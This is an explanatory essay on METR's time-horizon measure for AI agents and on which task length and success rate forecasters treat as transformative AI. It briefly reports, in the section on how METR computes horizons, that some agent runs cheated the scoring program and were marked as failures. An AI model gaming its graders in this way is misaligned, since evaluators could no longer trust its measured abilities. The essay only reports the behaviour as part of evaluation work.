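# Which task horizon and reliability level would mark transformative AI

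## What a time horizon measures and what "transformative" means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Researchers often rate agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs for the same task. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a statistical model predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to most of the leading models.

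The longest measured time horizon has grown exponentially, and forecasters often extend this trend to predict when transformative AI will arrive. They choose a task length and success rate as the threshold. The lengths range from two weeks of human work to ten years, and the success rates from 50 percent to nearly 100. Judging between these thresholds requires some knowledge of how METR calculates time horizons and what a forecaster claims by calling AI "transformative".

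### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take a minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip takes about eight hours. A program scores every result.

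METR then timed professional contractors, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that this keeps people who take much longer than others from dominating the estimate. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the paper, estimated in a later note for METR that an ordinary average would make the tasks only about 25 percent longer.

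The calculation excludes failed attempts. On tasks of a minute or more, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa defends the exclusion by arguing that the contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and relied on its researchers' estimates.

Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. METR now runs each task six times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of its results; the first study used eight runs. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is based on human scores. On the eight-hour research problems, an agent must match the average score that humans reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program and mark these as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an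 OpenAI coding model of November 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes under this rule, and 3 hours 50 minutes if the cheating runs counted as successes.

The last step is to fit a curve. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (ln T50 − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, T50 is its 50% horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. The fit finds the values of T50 and b that best match each agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals T50 the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Because the formula works with logarithms, only ratios of task length matter: each doubling of length divides the odds of success by the same factor, 2 to the power b. Solving for the length at which the chance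 is 80 percent gives the 80% horizon:

T80 = T50 / 4^(1/b)

Take GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. (A forum post from the week of the release, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives 25 minutes.) At the 80% horizon the odds of success are four to one, so b × ln(137/26) = ln 4, or b × 1.66 = 1.39, which makes b about 0.83. The formula then gives GPT-5 roughly a two in three chance of completing a one-hour task, a 26 percent chance for an eight-hour task and an 8 percent chance for a 40-hour task. Each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 1.8.

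The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every pattern of success rates. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 5.3 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so the curve's symmetry puts its 20% horizon at 5.3 times longer than the 50% horizon, or about 12 hours, even if the agent's actual success rate on 12-hour tasks is different. Kwa acknowledges this in a note for METR and adds that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

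The assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time has also been criticized. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, the straight line fits reasonably well. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes falls inside the flat range, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon by many minutes, so early 80% horizons should be treated with some care.

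### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, expressed as the time a person would need for them. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. A long series of short tasks also doesn't count as a long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still have a length of one hour, because a thousand people could divide them up. By a long task, METR means something more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

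Longer units follow the same convention. A work week is 40 hours, a work month about 167 and a work year about 2,000. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours for the month because people cannot work around the clock. A calendar month has about 730 hours, so reading "one month" as clock time raises the threshold by more than two doublings.

A time horizon also depends on whose hours are counted. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. People who already know a project are far quicker. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between two and eight hours of an experienced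 employee's time. It probably does not hold exactly, because the test covered a small number of issues at one organisation, and a newcomer has time to learn the code on a project of several weeks. But a forecaster who equates a 40-hour horizon with a week of a senior engineer's output is overestimating what the agent can do.

The 50 percent success rate that defines an agent's horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR checked this for GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a second attempt would often be wasted, and on many tasks the first is enough. But a user can't tell from a task's length which group it belongs to.

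The published horizons are for software and closely related research. An agent's horizon varies with the kind of task, and METR's chart shows one of the longer ones. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar, while those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The software tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to deal with.

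### The measurements from March 2025 to November 2026

The best 50% horizon was about one hour when METR published the first paper, and about a work week by November 2026. The later figures are more uncertain and come from more scattered sources. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes it from a report in The Information on METR's update of 20 November.

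| Date of measurement | Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min | – | tdo |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | – | METR |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | METR |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | Cotra |
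| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 h | – | Faisal |

The intervals widen because few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the agents. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve, so when only a few hard tasks remain, the result depends heavily on which of them are in the sample. Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Cotra points out that long tasks are also more likely than short ones to have a human time that was guessed, not measured. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its record, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

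The November update responded to this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are "getting harder to measure" as they grow. The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The set also includes more open-ended work, on which models did worse than on coding. The work-week figure is therefore based on different tasks from the figures above it in the table, so the rows are less comparable than they appear.

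Time horizons have grown faster than the first paper's main trend implied. Kwa and colleagues found that the best 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240 days), though they saw signs of faster growth since 2024. By August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The latest figure, which Faisal again takes from The Information, is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The horizon grew from one hour in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, which is 5.3 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months, fairly close to that figure.

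Cotra's essay shows that the change of pace surprised an informed observer. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with about a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Within two months, Cotra thought that guess looked much too low. The November horizon of one work week is right at the edge of the January range.

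The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. A task set that happens to be easy or hard for AI shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so the growth rate changes little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by treating the human times as uncertain and including that uncertainty throughout the analysis. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

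An error of that size in the level is tolerable when forecasting the date of a threshold, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. An error in the pace matters far more, because its effect on the date grows with the distance to the threshold. At the old rate of one doubling every 207 days, reaching any given threshold would take almost twice as long. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could affect the measured pace, and the public data cannot rule it out. If METR assigned its stronger contractors to its harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be steeper than measured.

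### From a world transformed to a length of task

The term "transformative AI" is older than the time horizon and does not refer to task length. Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more concrete examples included AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, and AI that could perform the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016 at a cost similar to that of human workers. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Cotra quantified the idea by defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable.

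These definitions specify an effect but not how AI produces it. The same growth might come from huge numbers of agents doing week-long tasks under human direction or from a few that run ten-year projects alone. To derive a task length from the effect, a forecaster must also say which work AI has to take over and how much of that work people can still divide up and check.

The nearest candidate is automated coding, meaning AI that can do all the programming at a company that builds AI. It is partly a practical choice, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the trend applies to them directly. Automated coding would not be transformative in Karnofsky's or Cotra's sense, but forecasts include it because it might bring on the other milestones quickly by speeding up the development of better AI.

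Other forecasters put the milestone at AI research as a whole, which includes deciding what to study and interpreting the results as well as writing the code. One of the two dangers METR tests for is close to this. It is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or that sets off a rapid "intelligence explosion" in some other way.

The most demanding target is the automation of most work, in offices and perhaps outside them. It is the closest to the original definitions but also the furthest from what METR's software tasks can measure.

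Long horizons are ambiguous in a way that short ones are not, so a target alone does not determine the threshold. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project with no feedback. Most human projects that last for months involve other people, while the tasks METR had at the time were all self-contained, with no exchanges between the agent and a human. Kwa concluded that the question had no right answer.

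## The view that two weeks to a month of work is enough

The lowest thresholds are weeks long. Researchers at METR extrapolated their trend to a time horizon of one work month at a 50 percent success rate, and chose a month because of what a person can achieve in that time. Cotra has argued that about two work weeks might be enough for software projects of any size, provided the agent succeeds consistently. She bases this on how people divide up work, and doubts that much of it is longer than a few weeks in any sense that matters for an AI.

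### METR's line at one work month

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as the task length for forecasting when AI could produce great economic value on its own and when it could cause a catastrophe. Their first reason comes from *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), in which Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that an AI able to outdo experts at month-long tasks could write large software applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. Their second reason is that a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month. An agent that can work for that long might learn the background of a job as an employee does, and then take on work that depends on it.

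The comparison with new employees is loose. Kwa and colleagues cite a range of a few weeks to more than a year for settling into a job, so a month is near the short end. Because METR's tasks need little background, an agent could also reach a one-month horizon on them without learning how a particular company works.

The choice of 50 percent has more to do with measurement. To find a horizon at a given success rate, researchers need many tasks on which the agent succeeds at about that rate. At 95 or 98 percent, they would need a very large set with almost no faulty tasks, because an agent that fails a broken task looks unreliable. The choice also made little difference to the trend. The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with every 207 days for the 50 percent horizons. A forecaster who wants a one-month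 horizon at 80 percent instead of 50 percent therefore has to wait another two to two and a half doublings.

None of this shows that an agent that fails half of its month-long tasks would change the world. Kwa and colleagues relied on intuition for that claim, writing in an early version of their paper that such a system seemed likely to be "transformative for our society" even with a 50 percent success rate.

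A better argument for 50 percent reliability is that attempts are cheap. In METR's study, more than 80 percent of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of an expert's pay for the same task. Paying people to check the results may cost more. If a person checks every result and redoes the failures, delegating saves time only when checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by the time the person would need to do the whole task. At a 50 percent success rate, checking has to take less than half as long as doing the task.

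METR's staff needed 3.5 minutes on average to review an attempt to fix an issue in their own code. If they used an agent with a 50 percent success rate, an issue they could fix in 5 minutes would take them 6 minutes on average, including review and fixing the issue themselves when the agent fails. A 20-minute issue would take 13.5 minutes, a saving of about a third. If checking a month of work takes days rather than weeks, an agent that succeeds half the time is well worth using. But people would still have to do half of the month-long tasks themselves, so the change would fall far short of an industrial revolution.

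In the paper's abstract, Kwa and colleagues make the narrower claim that, if the results carry over to real software work, the trend implies that within five years AI will automate many software tasks that take people a month. They add that they are forecasting a one-month horizon only on software tasks, though they think such an AI may be quite capable in general, because different AI abilities have tended to improve together. They also point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it means AI that can do every task that experts can, would have an infinite horizon. An agent with a horizon of exactly one month would therefore not be an AGI under that definition.

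Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, drew a stronger conclusion from the same chart. In the week METR published it, he wrote that the trend "appears to get us to 'AGI' by 2028". Kwa and colleagues projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or quite possibly in 2027 or early 2028 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. Growth since then has been closer to the faster rate. In November 2026, the best agent had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, two doublings short of a month.

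METR's researchers expected some of the effects earlier. Kwa and colleagues thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for the one-month horizon. In episode 47 of Filan's podcast (2026), David Rein said METR would become a lot more concerned at a 40-hour horizon. He said people might then be able to hand over weeks of work to AI systems, and he could imagine this speeding up AI progress "quite a bit".

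Rein called the figure a heuristic and had become less sure of it. In a randomized METR experiment, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer with AI tools and badly misjudged the effect. Rein suggested that people may not be able to specify tasks clearly enough to delegate them well, and that automatic scoring may make agents look more capable than they are. Since the best agent has now reached about 40 hours, Rein's heuristic is the first of these thresholds that forecasters can check against events.

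### What METR took from Ngo's scale

Ngo proposed treating AGI as a matter of degree. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The AI itself has no time limit. A one-hour AGI would have to beat experts at sitting exams, writing short articles and diagnosing patients. A one-day AGI would have to beat them at negotiating business deals and developing new apps. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at supervising large projects, becoming proficient in new fields and writing a new operating system, and a one-year AGI would have to beat them at basically everything.

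Ngo chose time as the scale because staying coherent over a long period is hard, even for people. The longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles those in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather less data from it.

METR's measure is much less demanding than Ngo's. Ngo's AI must beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, while METR's agents do software and related research. An agent in METR's tests only has to reach a pass mark, and at its 50% horizon it may miss that mark half the time. Kwa and colleagues cite Ngo's list as a reason to choose a month, but the list describes the achievements of a much more capable system than the one they measure. An agent could reach a one-month horizon on software and still be unable to run a company.

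A comment on Ngo's post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, shows how large this difference is. Kokotajlo expected AI to automate "huge portions" of AI research by the time it could do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of up to 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. On METR's measure, the best agents had passed 33 minutes by early 2025, when AI was nowhere near automating that much research. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's prediction, because those agents could do only about half of the 33-minute software tasks, and far fewer of some other kinds. A short threshold can be reasonable if the standard is high and covers nearly all work, so a task length means little without the rest of the definition.

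### Cotra's argument that long projects divide

Cotra published the argument for 80 hours in March 2026, two weeks after METR reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The argument starts from how easily several people can share a task.

People can hardly share a one-hour task. Someone debugging a failing test chooses each step based on the result of the last one, and would gain nothing by giving a colleague one error message to read. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognizable parts, but they keep affecting each other. For example, the rules of the game depend on how the graphics work. Having one person make all the small decisions is probably still the fastest way to finish it.

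Once a task takes about a month, it starts to be worth dividing among several people. For example, a team building an online shop can write a design document and then work on the checkout page and the inventory screen at the same time. Work that would take one person several years nearly always has smaller milestones that different people can handle. Cotra concludes that very few tasks are a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long. A mathematician's year of work on a hard conjecture may be one. Most large software projects may be more like an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks.

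If an extreme version of this is true, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their work week dividing the current goal into parts, and other agents would do those parts. All of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project. The claim is about software. Cotra thought fully automating AI research would also take better judgment and creativity, and gave it only a 10 percent chance by the end of 2026.

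Cotra expects that the plan "probably won't fully work". Even on projects with careful record-keeping, it helps a lot if everyone has an intuitive grasp of the whole. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without this grasp might itself be a two-month task. A manager agent would then need a horizon of about 333 hours, roughly two doublings beyond 80 hours.

Whether a fixed horizon is enough therefore depends on how planning time grows with project length. If planning always takes a third as long as the project, a three-year project needs a year of planning, and no fixed horizon is enough for everything. If planning time grows much more slowly, a horizon of a few months might cover nearly all software work. Cotra's single guess, about six-month projects, is consistent with both possibilities.

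Experience with companies favors slower growth, since they build operating systems that no one employee fully understands. But companies rarely divide the work cleanly in advance. Their staff talk constantly and change the plan when the parts don't fit. Agents could do the same, and Cotra notes that they are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and tracking than people would tolerate. It is less certain that agents have the judgment to plan well. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing a test differs from dividing a project, but both require deciding what matters before there is any result to check.

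### Measuring a team's time

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the hours one person would need alone. This would account for tasks that can be divided among people.

Suppose a project takes one person 1,000 hours: 50 to plan it, 900 to build ten separate parts, and 50 to put them together. Ten people working in parallel could build the parts in 90 hours, so the team would need 50 + 90 + 50 = 190 hours. If Cunningham is right, the project is about as hard for an AI as an indivisible 190-hour task. In the extreme version of Cotra's argument, the team's time stops growing at about 80 hours, however large the project gets.

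The two measures have been almost the same so far because METR's tasks ranged from one second to perhaps 20 hours, and people can't usefully share work that short. For longer tasks, the two could quickly diverge. Cotra therefore predicted that, if Cunningham's idea was right, the ordinary time horizon should start to grow faster than exponentially "about now", meaning March 2026.

The measurements since then show no clear jump. The horizon grew from about 12 hours in February to 40 in November, which is 1.7 doublings in nine months and somewhat slower than the average since March 2025. Cotra's guess that it would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year also looks too high so far. This is only weak evidence against Cunningham's view, because the February estimate was very uncertain and METR then changed its tasks. METR's rule against tasks that split into independent parts may also have kept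 large divisible projects out of the new set, in which case its results would not show the jump even if agents had become much better at such projects.

### Todd's argument that agents could work indefinitely

Todd reaches a similar conclusion without relying entirely on splitting long projects into shorter tasks. Todd argues that once agents can complete multi-week tasks on their own, companies can manage them much like employees, and a manager can take on hundreds at once. Giving every AI researcher ten such "digital engineers" could more than double the field's productivity. With a little oversight, the agents could probably also work on multi-year projects, such as a doctoral thesis, in chunks of several weeks or months.

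Todd also suggests that agents might cross a threshold of reliability beyond which they can act indefinitely. Todd asks what missing skill would stop an AI that can do multi-month tasks from doing multi-year ones. If there is no such skill, the horizon should grow faster and faster as agents approach the threshold.

An agent can work indefinitely only if it notices and repairs its mistakes before they ruin the project. Kwa and colleagues found some progress on this when they examined failed runs by two older OpenAI models. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while its successor o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 was still unreliable, and it gave up or submitted an unchecked answer too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

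Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already suggested a possible missing skill in a comment on Ngo's post. Byrnes once helped design an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. After a month or two of puzzling over it, Byrnes had developed a set of concepts specific to that device and could say at once how a weaker laser would affect its performance. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might also take a month, but it doesn't require developing a new way of thinking about an unfamiliar object. Byrnes expected language models to be able to write the summary fairly soon, but never to do the lidar work without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be smaller than they would seem without the scale.

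Byrnes's "never" now looks too strong, because it also covered unusual programming problems that take a person a few weeks to think through, and the best agent already has a 50% horizon of a work week on software. The example still counts against low thresholds, because an agent could reach a one-month horizon on work like the book summary but fail at work like the lidar design. It is a weaker objection to Todd's step from months to years, because an agent that could do all kinds of month-long work would already have the skill Byrnes describes.

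Todd doubts the trend for another reason. Developers have improved agents by rewarding them for success, which works well on one-hour tasks. Success on a long, poorly defined task is much harder to judge, so this training may stop helping beyond some task length, and the horizon would then level off. Todd also allows that by 2030 agents might complete well-defined month-long tasks half the time but still be unreliable at messier work that needs a lot of background, in which case the people in charge of projects would remain a bottleneck.

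### How consistent an agent has to be

Cotra's argument is about agents that "consistently" do 80-hour tasks, which is a much stricter standard than the 50% success rate behind METR's headline figure. The old task set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Cotra gives no number for "consistently", but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. A work year contains 25 tasks of 80 hours. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of completing each one, nobody checks its work, and a single failure ruins the project. Its chance of finishing the year's work is p to the power 25. The logistic curve that METR fits to an agent's results also gives the 50% horizon that the agent would need:

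T50 = 80 hours × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

With b at 0.83, the steepness of GPT-5's curve, the results are as follows.

| Success rate on 80-hour tasks | Chance of completing 25 in a row | 50% horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 34 million | 80 hours |
| 80% | 0.4% | 2.5 work months |
| 90% | 7% | 7 work months |
| 97% | 47% | 2.6 work years |
| 99% | 78% | 10 work years |

On this strict reading, Cotra's two-week threshold is equivalent to the multi-year horizons that other forecasters require. The larger figures are rough because they extrapolate GPT-5's curve far beyond the tasks METR used to fit it. An agent with a steeper curve would need a shorter 50% horizon. On GPT-5's curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of one work month would complete a two-day task about 87 percent of the time, so Todd was somewhat optimistic in expecting nearly 100 percent reliability on multi-day tasks by the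 time agents could do multi-week tasks half the time.

The assumption that nobody checks the work is too pessimistic for most software. If a test catches each failure and the agent can try again, a 50% success rate means two attempts per part on average, which is practical if each attempt costs little. But this works only if failing once doesn't make the next attempt less likely to succeed, and in METR's tests GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If the same held for the 80-hour parts, about eight of the 25 would remain unfinished until someone divided them differently or did them by hand.

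So the argument needs a success rate above 50 percent, and how far above depends on how soon checks catch mistakes. A rate of 80 percent may be enough where tests reveal a failure immediately and people or other agents deal with the parts that get stuck. The rate has to be close to the 97 percent in the table if mistakes stay hidden until the parts are combined. For comparison, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would complete about 36 percent of 80-hour tasks if its curve were as steep as GPT-5's.

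### Working with others

Thomas Kwa thinks speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught". It is unclear how much feedback from a manager a long horizon assumes. Kwa points out in a note for METR that nobody has defined exactly which tasks a month-long test set should represent, so different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends. METR's self-contained tasks also leave out the collaboration that most months-long work involves.

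The lack of collaboration in METR's tests could bias the results in either direction. Kwa and colleagues expect tasks to be harder when an agent has to coordinate or compete with other agents. But agents in METR's tests can't ask a manager what to do next, as an employee on a month-long project can. An agent with a horizon of only one or two weeks might therefore do well on a longer project with a good manager, though it might also handle meetings and conflicting requests badly.

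The objection is more serious for Cotra's plan. As Cotra says, people collaborate on month-long projects partly because dividing them saves time. But dividing a project among agents replaces the difficulty of working alone for a long time with that of coordinating, which METR's tasks did not test. Agents with an 80-hour horizon on self-contained tasks could do the parts of a project, but as a group they might still fail to agree on what the parts should be, or to notice that two of them had made incompatible assumptions.

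Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI takes over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each rescue will take a person longer. If each rescue took twice as long, the agent would save no more human time than before. Kwa still counts the predicted date of the one-month horizon among the most important results of METR's paper, along with the doubling time. Researchers can use the prediction to check whether the trend continues, but reaching one month on schedule would not by itself show how much human work the agents had replaced.

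## The view that automating coding needs months to years at 80 percent

Some forecasters estimate the task horizon an AI would need to do all of the programming at a company that builds AI. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic did this in their coding forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that came out in April 2025. They agreed on the job and on a success rate of 80 percent, but Lifland's best guess for the required horizon was ten work years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half, an 80-fold difference.

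### What the AI has to replace

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. With such an AI, the leading company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would therefore have 3,000 agents doing the work of 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The agents must be able to write the code for experiments in every researcher's specialty, but they don't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

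A time horizon doesn't measure speed or price, so Lifland and Jurkovic made their estimate in two steps. They first estimated the horizon an AI would need to do as good a job as all the company's programmers together, while being at least as fast and cheap as a person. They then added time for making that AI 30 times faster and cheaper, with a median of four months. This allowance is short because METR's agents were already about five times as fast as people on average, and about 30 times cheaper on a typical task.

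In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, adopted an easier milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an "automated coder", which only has to replace the company's coding staff. The AI qualifies if the company could remove all its human coders, run the AI on 5 percent of its computing power, and work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI has to cover the whole range of coding. An AI that did 95 percent of the work superbly would fall short if the remaining 5 percent brought the project to a halt.

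The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) rephrased this to say that the company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This test compares AI alone with people alone. A company could pass it and still keep every engineer, because people working with AI might do better than either alone.

### How six months became ten years

Lifland measured task length by how long real coding work at an AI company would take the best people if they had strong incentives to finish quickly. On that scale, Lifland thought a horizon of six work months would be enough, since an AI that could fairly consistently do six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from one week to 12 years, and anything under a week seemed "highly unlikely to be enough".

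METR's trend uses a different scale, based on METR's own tasks and contractors. To use the trend, Lifland had to guess what horizon METR would report for an AI that met the six-month standard, if METR added much longer tasks of the same kind and timed people in the same way. Lifland guessed ten work years, with an interval of one month to 1,200 years. This raises the requirement from six work months (1,000 hours) to ten work years (20,000 hours), a factor of 20, or a little over four doublings.

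Part of the correction accounts for difficulties that METR's tasks leave out. Lifland guessed that the most important was poor feedback, because engineers at companies often can't quickly test whether their work is right. An agent could complete very long tasks like METR's and still get stuck on much shorter projects that lack a quick test.

The rest reflects the slower speed of METR's contractors, who were fairly competent but were not the best in the field, were not always experts in the task, and were new to the code. The 5- to 18-fold gap in speed between them and METR's own staff could by itself account for most of a factor of 20. But Lifland expected familiarity to matter less on long tasks, where a newcomer has time to learn. Some of METR's scoring programs are less forgiving than a real employer would be, which points the other way.

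Lifland estimated the factor of 20 by judgment and did not say how much each of these reasons contributed. The intervals reflect the uncertainty in that estimate. The correction raises the short end from one week to one month, a factor of about four, and the long end from 12 years to 1,200, a factor of 100. Lifland conceded that 1,200 years "sounds high" but thought the gap between METR's tasks and real work might be that large.

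Later evidence suggests a smaller correction for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, with no sign that the gap is growing quickly. If that ratio held for much longer work, Lifland's six months would become 12 to 18 months on METR's scale. It might not hold, because missing feedback could hurt performance more over six months than over a day. The essay also estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, though its author had expected a factor of about four. Changing the kind of task can therefore shift a horizon by as much as Lifland's whole correction.

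Jurkovic applied no such correction. The estimate of 1.5 work months comes from an interval of 16 to 4,000 hours (two work years) and rests partly on how METR's contractors performed. Scored by the same rules as the agents, with their failures included, the contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. Jurkovic inferred that AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its own horizon reached 90 minutes. Jurkovic also thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues, and that ten years was a sensible upper bound on the length of task an AI would ever need to do.

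The 90-minute figure is weak support, because if Kwa is right that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, a company's own engineers would score much higher. The definition also requires an AI to match all the programmers together, which is more than automating large parts of the work with some help from colleagues. This may explain some of the 80-fold difference, since Jurkovic's argument is about an AI that does most of the job and Lifland's is about one that does all of it. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt also thought that an AI with an 80% horizon of one month would still be some way from fully automating AI research, though that target includes more than coding.

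### Why 80 percent

An AI that replaces human staff has to do only as well as they do, and they sometimes fail. Lifland reasoned that if an AI's abilities were as well-rounded as a person's, the required success rate would be somewhat below 50 percent. METR sets a task's length at the typical time of the people who completed it. Roughly half of those people took longer, and others never finished. Lifland and Jurkovic counted an AI's attempt as a success only if it was at least as quick and cheap as a person's, so an AI exactly as good as METR's contractors would succeed less than half the time.

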